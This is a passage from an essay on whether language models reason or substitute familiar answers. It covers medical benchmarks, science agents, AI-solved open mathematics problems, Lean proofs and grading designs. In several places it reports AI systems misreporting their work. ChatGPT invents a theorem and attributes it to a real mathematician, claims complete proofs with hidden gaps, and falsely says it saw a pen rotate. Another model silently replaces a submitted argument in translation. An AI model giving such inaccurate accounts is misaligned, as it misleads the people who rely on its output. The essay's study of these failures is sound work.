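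The finished paper contains a new factorisation theorem, which splits a complicated calculation into simpler parts, and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI. It produced a valuable result only because an expert found the substitutions.

### Medical questions without the familiar answer

Testing models on medical exam questions takes less work than supervising a whole project. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68 after writing out their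 reasoning.

| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

These figures come from the article's table. Its text instead gives drops of 34 points for Claude, 37 for Gemini and 26 for GPT-4o, so the table's rows for those three models may be in the wrong order.

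Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the new format is probably harder for any solver. A doctor answering the original version only has to judge that reassurance is better than the other options, but in the new version has to be sure that every other option is wrong. If a solver correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and these judgements are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. A drop of about 20 points could occur without any substitution. Bedi and colleagues didn't report how well doctors do on the new version, which would have shown how much harder it is.

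The wrong answers don't show much about why a model failed either. In the altered competition problems, a model that relied on memory could give the old answer, and researchers could recognise it. In this study the old answer isn't among the options, so a model that remembers it has to choose something else. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a wrong answer came from substitution, from not knowing enough about the other options, or from failing to check each one.

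Asking the same questions without answer options would help separate these explanations. If a model wrote "reassurance" but chose an unnecessary treatment in the altered version, it had the knowledge but failed to reject a wrong option. If it couldn't suggest reassurance unless it was listed, it probably lacked the knowledge.

The two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Later models also have more medical knowledge. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam. Those questions kept their correct options, so the scores don't show whether later models would still lose accuracy when the familiar answer is missing.

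### Agents that ignore their own evidence

An agent is a language model with software that runs tools for it, such as a program that performs an experiment, and returns the results. It can therefore gather evidence that contradicts its first idea. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* opens with an example of a chatbot, rather than an agent, failing to use such evidence. A YouTuber asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen horizontally with both hands and let go of one end. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would swing down. He then showed it live video of himself holding the pen level with one hand, and it replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

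The main study behind the Science News report is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, including identifying the chemicals in a solution, working out the structure of a molecule and simulating materials. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b), each with two kinds of scaffold, the software that prompts the model and connects it to its tools.

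To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label what each step of an agent's trace did, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or updating a belief. Claude also marked which steps depended on which others, and the researchers searched the resulting networks for patterns. For example, they counted a result as ignored evidence if no later step used it. Science News reports that this analysis covered 619 tasks.

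| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Agent gathered evidence and then ignored it | 68% |
| Agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These numbers may overstate the problem. A trace counts towards the 68% even if the agent ignored evidence only once. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine tasks with a well-defined procedure, where many results may not need a response. It was lowest, at 60%, in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent's first idea was right, so it doesn't measure how often agents changed their minds when they should have. The traces that Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled also included some of its own.

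Even so, a rate of 60% in tasks that depend on evidence is high enough to suggest a real failure to check. It is weaker evidence of substitution, because the labels don't record whether the agent kept a familiar explanation or a poor one of its own.

Better scaffolding made little difference. In a statistical model of success, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability. The researchers also gave agents part of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps were enough to improve results in routine tasks, but in tasks about chemicals and molecular structures, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

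But the study compared only two general-purpose scaffolds. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a different scaffold, which takes an agent through a full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and updated belief. On three research tasks, the agent with this scaffold stated a belief and revised it in light of the evidence, which an ordinary planning agent never did. Its final verdicts depended on its reading of the evidence rather than its first guesses. This is encouraging, though an agent told to write an update will tend to write one. The paper also acknowledges that the agent may not have tested its favourite hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

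### Reversing the evidence

To measure how often agents revise an answer when they should, researchers need to know what the evidence supports. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, controlled this by editing the data. They used 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell. For each question, they made one version of the data without the relevant evidence and another in which the evidence supported a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance for each question to confirm that every edit had the intended effect.

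In one test, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after the gene PECAM1 had been deleted from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left". The benchmark marked this answer as fully correct.

Agents that used Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Only 41% of answers met all three conditions. Many of the others were correct, but the agent could have reached them from memory or by eliminating the other options.

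On ten questions about genes, agents gave up the familiar answer and followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs. They followed it in 93% when Zhang and Li hid the genes' names. The agents could evidently do the analysis, so lack of skill doesn't explain most of the failures. The names seem to have prompted a remembered answer, which makes this some of the clearest evidence of substitution in scientific work.

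In some of these runs, the agent may have kept the familiar answer because it suspected a labelling error. Biologists already know what many of these genes do, so a scientist might reasonably suspect the same if the data contradicted that knowledge. Hiding the names removes the reason for suspicion as well as the familiar cue, so the rise to 93% fits this explanation as well as substitution. A careful scientist would still report the conflict, but the scoring gives no credit for doing so when the evidence is reversed. Separating the agents that reported a conflict from those that silently kept the familiar answer would show how many of these runs were substitution.

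## What success on open mathematical problems shows

Correct solutions to open mathematical problems are the strongest evidence that language models can reason, because no training text contains those solutions. By contrast, a model can often answer a question about genes from memory, because biologists have already published the answer.

Some problems thought to be open have already been solved. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro answered several questions attributed to the mathematician Paul Erdős in January 2026, and that one of them had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for choosing an olympiad team. A forgotten solution is much less likely for a famous problem that experts have worked on for decades.

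### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement by shrinking the grid. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edges has 4 others at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore puts those 16 points one unit away.

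With better choices than 65, this method gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some positive constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that it must do so however the points are arranged, so that no fixed ε > 0 allows n^(1 + ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked, simplified and commented on the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

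The proof treats each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. Erdős's construction amounts to finding many such fractions with a common denominator. The new proof looks for them in larger number systems, or number fields, where each number has several versions. For example, the rules of arithmetic can't distinguish √2 from −√2, so 1 + √2 has the versions 2.41 and −0.41. For a field whose numbers have *f* complex versions, not counting mirror images, the simplified proof goes like this:

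1. Pick an ordinary prime, such as 101, that splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors in the field. The number of ways to combine these factors grows exponentially with f.
2. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes. If there are far more combinations than classes, many combinations share a class, and comparing them gives many numbers whose versions all have absolute value 1.
3. Take the numbers in the field that have a fixed denominator and whose versions all lie within a fixed window. Adding a number from step 2 moves every version by exactly one unit, so numbers that aren't too near the edge stay in the window.
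4. Keep one version of each number. The results are points in an ordinary plane, and each move from step 3 joins two points that are one unit apart.

Suppose this gives 100ᶠ points, each with about 2ᶠ partners. Then n is 100ᶠ and 2ᶠ is about n^0.15, so there are roughly n^1.15 pairs however large f becomes. This works only if the window keeps enough points as f grows, and a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite sequence of fields for which it does. The real gain is much smaller than in this example. In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

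Most of these parts already existed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a sorting argument like step 2, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to find suitable primes. According to Alon and colleagues, one new idea was to let the number of versions grow without limit. Erdős had used more and more primes in one field, whereas the model fixed the set of primes and varied the field.

Will Sawin, one of the nine, says people might have missed this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's method is to try it in another fixed field. Every such field gives essentially the same bound, so people had no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed to find one. He had thought of letting the fields grow in this way, but calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

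The original proof was also more complicated than necessary, because the model used many primes and Sawin noticed that one is enough. More primes give more combinations in step 2, but they also make suitable fields harder to find. If the model built its fields from ℓ primes, it could use a number of splitting primes proportional to ℓ². The gain was then exponential in ℓ², while the penalty grew only like e^(cℓ log ℓ), so the gain exceeds the penalty for large ℓ. A solver that had only matched a familiar name to each step would have had no reason to get this balance right. The model probably wasn't reciting the published work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which would have made the balancing unnecessary.

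The result doesn't seem to have been a chance success by one model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the same central design without internet access, after 15 rounds of exploration. Its developers already knew the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the task.

### New combinations of known ideas

The result can be read as a recombination of known techniques. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, tried to judge how much was new by asking what hints an expert would need to find the proof. The first hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid, and a later one would be to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers suspects the full list would be fairly short, but calls this wild speculation. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without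 any hesitation".

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. But most people believed the conjecture, and few specialists in discrete geometry knew the number theory. Thomas Bloom attributes the model's success to patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

In August, Gowers (2026) considered in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples. Most of the famous problems they had solved by then were settled by counterexamples, including the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. But it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he refuted the statement that beyond every number N there is an odd number that isn't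 such a sum, by showing that some N is an exception. Nobody would call his theorem a counterexample, so Gowers suggests looking at which part of the statement the solver has to work on.

Gowers also notes that models can prove difficult statements, and many more results have appeared since that essay. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. Models aren't limited to finding counterexamples, since only 21% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

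The label is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a result needed. A computer might by luck find a single number that disproves a conjecture, but the unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of point sets, and most of the work is proving that these sets have enough pairs of points exactly one unit apart.

Some of the October results reused human methods in surprising places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks that they apply repeatedly.

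Models seem to share habits. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The earlier results a model used were nearly twice as similar to those in other AI proofs as to those in the human proofs. Solvers that relied on cues would show such preferences, but so would mathematicians with the same training.

Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI accounts of 11 problems, including the unit distance conjecture, with 58 human papers on the same problems. Software scored each text on six measures, based mostly on its words and phrases. The differences below are in standard deviations of the human papers' scores, and a positive number means the AI accounts scored higher.

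| Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |

The human papers addressed problems that AI systems later reported solving or advancing, so they naturally claimed less and raised more questions. Ding also points out that the study compares public texts and doesn't show how anyone thought. The lower score for assumptions and limits still matters, because readers need both to check that a method applies.

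"Recombination" describes where the parts of a proof came from, but combining them still takes reasoning in any useful sense of the word. The solver has to establish that each known theorem applies and that the pieces fit together. The unit distance proof does this, and it would fail if the model had ignored the theorems' conditions. Models may still be worse than the best mathematicians at finding ideas far from anything in the literature.

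### What a formal proof settles

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Liu, the proof consists of a short note and reportedly about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a viscous fluid, can break down even without an outside force. People worked with the models on both proofs, so these results are less direct evidence of what a model can do alone.

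A proof assistant can check 17 million lines, which nobody could do by hand. It would reject the one-line answer "by the extreme value theorem" from the first section, because the solver could assert that (0,1) is closed but couldn't prove it.

A formal proof therefore excludes premise smuggling, since every claim the conclusion depends on needs its own proof. A solver could get around this by adding an unproved claim as a new axiom or by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which accepts a statement without proof, but a program can easily search for both.

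Lean can't check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone mistakenly formalised the question about (0,1) with a closed interval, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. When OpenAI released its October results, 42% of them had complete Lean proofs. Days later, Leech and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

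The dispute over an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows why such details matter. According to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had proved a breakdown for these equations. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem exactly: for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest moving so that its greatest speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays bounded. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem lists four alternatives, and the theorem covers the two that allow a force. It left open the two without a force, which experts consider harder and more interesting. Someone who heard only that a model had proved "Navier–Stokes blow-up" could easily have thought that the result covered those as well.

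Liu writes that people also disputed who deserved credit and whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The most detailed objection is to the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but show that the code doesn't follow the argument in OpenAI's paper.

They illustrate the problem with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and at x = 0 the wrong one gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

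One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and these differences don't show that it is. The formal proof succeeds with the weaker lemma, so the theorem evidently doesn't depend on the stronger one. But a reader who wants to rely on the stronger lemma has to check its written proof.

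They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their claim covers all possible mathematical texts, so it is still possible to compare one proof with its translation. *AIProver* (2026) lists workable criteria. Each intermediate lemma should appear in the Lean version with a matching statement, and the main proof should use it in the same place. The Lean version should also follow the same method and add no assumptions. A model could easily write a persuasive explanation full of substitutions alongside a sound formal proof, and only such a comparison would reveal the substitutions.

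### First Proof's second batch

A correct solution to an open problem shows that a system can reason. To claim that it reasoned its way to a particular output, we need evidence from that output. Wood warns that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. The October release gives some idea of the success rate. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results, some of which cover only special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and a checking agent, OSVerify, found mistakes in each of 11 preprints.

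*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports every outcome for a smaller set of problems. The ten problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions, and each had a proof of at most eight pages. Unlike in the first round, the organisers ran the tests themselves, with no human help for the systems. Thirty experts refereed the anonymous solutions, with two or three reading each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

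Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that have models check and revise one another's work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own.

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
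| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem, and faults also disrupted Momus. The threshold for passing was somewhat subjective, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Much stronger models have appeared since the test in May 2026, so the reasons for failure are now more informative than the scores.

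The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Problem 2 concerned a Möbius band, a strip of paper with a half-twist, made from flat triangles. Richard Schwartz had already published a proof for smooth bands, but his new version of the problem let the triangles stretch. Three systems successfully adapted his proof, though some copied his terminology and even his labels without proper credit. Momus cited Schwartz's theorem instead of adapting the proof, but the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that distances on the paper stay the same.

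Three problems defeated every system. In Castelvecchi (2026), *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Lauren Williams says that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team says that some attempts lacked one unexpected idea, while others had the right basic plan but failed on the details. Both explanations fit the referees' comments:

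- Problem 4, in metric geometry, needed a new way to distinguish two similar problems. ProofCouncil found some of the ideas but not the most novel one, and admitted that its solution was incomplete. ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the same as the problem and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem.
- Problem 8 asked whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger one. ChatGPT wrote at length about the easy parts, then claimed that the crucial step followed by standard arguments, which were not sufficient.
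- Problem 10 asked for a known result about groups to be extended to objects called von Neumann algebras. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both had a workable plan, but ChatGPT cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. The referees said that this step was far from routine.

Problem 10 is an exception to Williams's pattern because its solution closely follows a published argument about groups. A similar published proof helps only if the system can adapt it.

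Problem 5 gives the best comparison between a reasoned proof and one that uses familiar technical phrases in place of reasoning. The problem is whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run distribution. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, by a different method from the human solution and with a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

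ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof. Its argument required a property to hold for every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only for almost every starting point. The gap was at the step ChatGPT had called the "key point", and the referees warned that a non-expert might miss it.

ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but ProofCouncil also consulted other models, and its work on problem 5 cost $313, compared with $11 for ChatGPT's. ProofCouncil's proof is good evidence that a system built around this model can reason about the problem, but it is no reason to trust ChatGPT's answer to the same problem.

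## Test designs that separate substitution from failed reasoning

To identify substitution, researchers have to rule out other causes of a wrong answer, such as a harder problem, a theorem learned wrongly or an ordinary slip. No single test can do this, but they could combine several. Most of these tests have been tried in some form, usually to grade proofs rather than to find out why they fail.

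### Varying the cue and the method separately

Some of the experiments described earlier changed whether a familiar method works, and others changed only the wording. A test that crosses the two changes has four versions of each problem. The question about continuous functions could look like this:

| | The theorem applies | The theorem does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook wording | Let f be continuous on [0,1]. Must f be bounded? | Let f be continuous on (0,1). Must f be bounded? |
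| Paraphrase | A rule gives a number for each x in [0,1]. By staying close enough to any x, we can keep the rule's values as close as we like to its value at x. Must there be a size that no value exceeds? | The same question, with (0,1) in place of [0,1] |

The answer is yes on the left and no on the right. A guess would be right half the time, so graders should also require a proof or a counterexample. The paraphrase leaves out "continuous" and "bounded", which suggest the extreme value theorem. It writes the interval the same way as the original so that neither wording draws more attention to the endpoints.

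Suppose two models answer many problems of this kind. These percentages are invented:

| | Textbook, applies | Paraphrase, applies | Textbook, does not apply | Paraphrase, does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Model B | 90 | 88 | 42 | 44 |

The models look nearly the same on the textbook versions alone, but textbook wording raises A's score by 10 points when the theorem applies and lowers it by 30 when it doesn't. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction, is 10 − (−30) = 40 points for A and 2 − (−2) = 4 points for B. Familiar words seem to mislead A on problems it can often solve without them. B fails about as often either way, perhaps because it is bad at finding counterexamples or never learned that the interval must be closed.

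The interaction is more useful than A's drop from 90 to 40 because it cancels out some differences in difficulty. If the open-interval problems were 20 points harder in both wordings, or the paraphrases 10 points harder on both intervals, the interaction would not change.

A small interaction doesn't rule out substitution in model B, though, because the model might translate the paraphrase back into "continuous function" and then cite the theorem without checking the interval. Graders would need to check whether B's wrong answers rely on the theorem.

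The test also needs a lot of problems. With 100 problems in each of the four versions, the 95% interval for A's interaction is about 40 ± 16 points, if we treat all the answers as independent. With 25 problems it is 40 ± 33, and the gap between A and B could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval to ± 10 would take about 270 problems. Comparing the four versions of each problem should reduce the number of problems needed somewhat, since the versions share much of their difficulty. Asking the same question ten times makes its score more precise but doesn't remove the need for more problems.

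Memorised problems can distort the result too. If A has memorised the textbook problems where the theorem applies, its score of 90 is too high, and so is the interaction. A model could also recall the counterexample 1/x. A better test would use new problems about less famous conditions, and the same controls for length limits and reasoning effort as the rewording experiments.

Fascendini and colleagues' matched riddles cover half of this design, because both versions sound like riddles. The interaction they report compares models with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. They also acknowledge that they haven't identified which features of a riddle cause the errors. The full design, still a proposal, would add two plainly worded versions of each riddle.

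*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports that the words "right triangle" often led models to apply Pythagoras' theorem even when the triangle had no 90° angle. But a "right triangle" without a right angle is a contradiction, so a solver might reasonably trust the words over the angles. The four versions above avoid this problem because everything in them is true.

### Auditing the conditions of each theorem

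Scores on matched problems can show that a model relies on cues, but not which step of a particular proof is wrong. To find that step, a checker can list every theorem the proof uses, the theorem's conditions, and where the proof establishes each condition. We can call this a hypothesis audit.

For example, every uniformly continuous function on (0,1) is bounded, and the first section gave a short and a full answer to that question. Both are correct, but only one passes the audit:

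| Condition of the extreme value theorem | "Yes, by the extreme value theorem" | Solution that first extends the function to [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| The function is continuous | Yes, because it is uniformly continuous | Yes, the extension is continuous |
| The interval is bounded | Yes | Yes |
| The interval includes its endpoints | Not established | Yes |

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee didn't run an audit like this, but they expected one to catch three of the four smuggled premises that their phrase search had missed. To catch the fourth, which involved no named theorem, the checker would also have to list unnamed rules of calculation.

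Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tried something close to a hypothesis audit. A model split each proof into steps and kept a "Theorem Ledger" of the outside results it relied on. To mark a step as verified, the model had to give a proof or precise source for each result and confirm that the result applied. If it could neither establish the step nor find a definite error, it left the step open.

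Sun tested this on 21 proofs from the First Proof project, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and compared it with simpler methods. To get credit for an invalid proof, the checker also had to identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
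| Codex 5.4 checks one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Codex 5.4 keeps a theorem ledger | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The ledger caught one more invalid proof than the sentence-by-sentence check but wrongly rejected one more valid proof, so both got 18 of 21 right. This is weak evidence that the ledger helps. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt only asked for flaws or gaps, although the model may have seen public discussions of these proofs in training.

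The ledger's false alarms show that an auditor needs to know a field's unwritten conventions as well as its theorems. One valid proof, for example, divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists in that field normally assume they are positive. The model did not add this assumption.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a way to make proofs easier to audit. A model rewrites a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. When one module uses another's conclusion, a checker verifies that the proof has already established the premises on which that conclusion depends.

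In one olympiad solution, a lemma established that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later step used the lemma as if it showed that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the error.

The rewriting can introduce errors. A model might silently repair a faulty argument, as GPT-6 Astra did when it turned a wrong factorisation into a valid Lean proof. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences it finds.

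A program can do part of the audit if the proof is written in a formal language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a simple formal language in which applying a rule to a statement that is neither assumed nor already proved is a distinct type of error. But most research proofs are still written in ordinary language, so someone has to judge whether each condition holds.

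### Asking for use as well as a definition

Asking a model to state a theorem helps show whether it knew a condition that its proof skipped. But *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

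The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of the concept, produce their own, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Failures counted only where the model had defined the concept correctly.

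| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled it so that guessing would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that this makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. The post halves all three rates, but according to the paper's description of its results, only the recognition scores were rescaled. If so, the models failed about 40% of the other two tasks.

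The post's stronger objection is to the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it, so these failures show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. But they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks, and Feynman's students, who could recite Brewster's law but not apply it, are a good counterexample to the assumption. The comparison is therefore unsupported, but the models still define concepts better than they use them.

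That gap doesn't establish substitution either. A model could know the rhyme scheme, try to follow it and choose the wrong word, which would be a reasoning failure. The models are also old. Mancoridis and colleagues separately asked models whether their own examples were correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time.

The same three tasks could work for theorems. For the extreme value theorem, researchers could ask a model to:

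1. state the theorem;
2. sort [0,1], (0,1) and the half-line x ≥ 0 by whether the theorem applies to continuous functions there;
3. give an unbounded continuous function on each of the other two; and
4. change the half-line problem so that the theorem applies.

Each request should be in a new conversation, separate from the proof, because stating the theorem could remind the model to check its conditions. If the model sorts the intervals correctly but cites the theorem on (0,1) in the proof, it had the knowledge and didn't apply it. If it groups (0,1) with [0,1], it more likely lacks the knowledge. This version for theorems is also a proposal.

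### Asking for the missing derivation

When a proof contains "by a standard argument", a grader can ask the model for the argument. If the model gives a valid one, the original omission was usually just a fault of exposition. If it makes a real attempt but gets it wrong, the grader can identify the faulty step. If it only gives another stock phrase or restates the claim, it is much more likely that the original phrase was a substitute for reasoning.

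A valid reply doesn't prove that the model had the argument when it wrote the proof, since the model may have worked it out only when asked. In Schwartz's physics project, for example, Claude derived the right formula only after he challenged the one it had copied. Graders should therefore record separately whether the original proof was complete and whether the model could complete it later.

The request can also suggest to the model that something is wrong, and the model might abandon a sound step just because a grader questioned it. To control for this, graders could ask about both suspicious steps and randomly chosen ones, including some that experts have already accepted. If the model withdraws many of the sound steps, its withdrawal of a bad one is only weak evidence that it found an error.

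### Giving credit for marking a gap

A test should deduct less credit when a model writes "I have not proved this step" than when it makes a false claim. Otherwise the model has the same incentive to bluff that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. BrokenArXiv, the test that asks models to prove false claims, gives 2 of 3 points for admitting that a proof is incomplete. Sun's ledger also separates unproved steps from false ones, although it rejects the whole proof if any step remains unproved.

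A simple rule for a single step would give 1 point for a valid argument, g points for an honestly marked gap, and −c points for an invalid argument. A model that thinks its argument has probability p of being valid expects

p − c(1 − p)

points for presenting it as a proof. This is more than g only if

p > (g + c)/(1 + c).

With g = 0.5 and c = 1, the model should claim a proof only when it is more than 75% confident.

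A model could exploit this rule by marking every step as unproved and collecting half the points. Some gaps also contain the entire problem. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. If it had marked that theorem as unproved, its answer would have been honest but would have made almost no progress. Graders could avoid rewarding such answers by scoring honesty and progress separately. An expert would have to judge progress by how much easier the remaining gap is than the original problem.

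### Checking every step

The most thorough way to find faults is to check the whole solution. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts labelled all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, which took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

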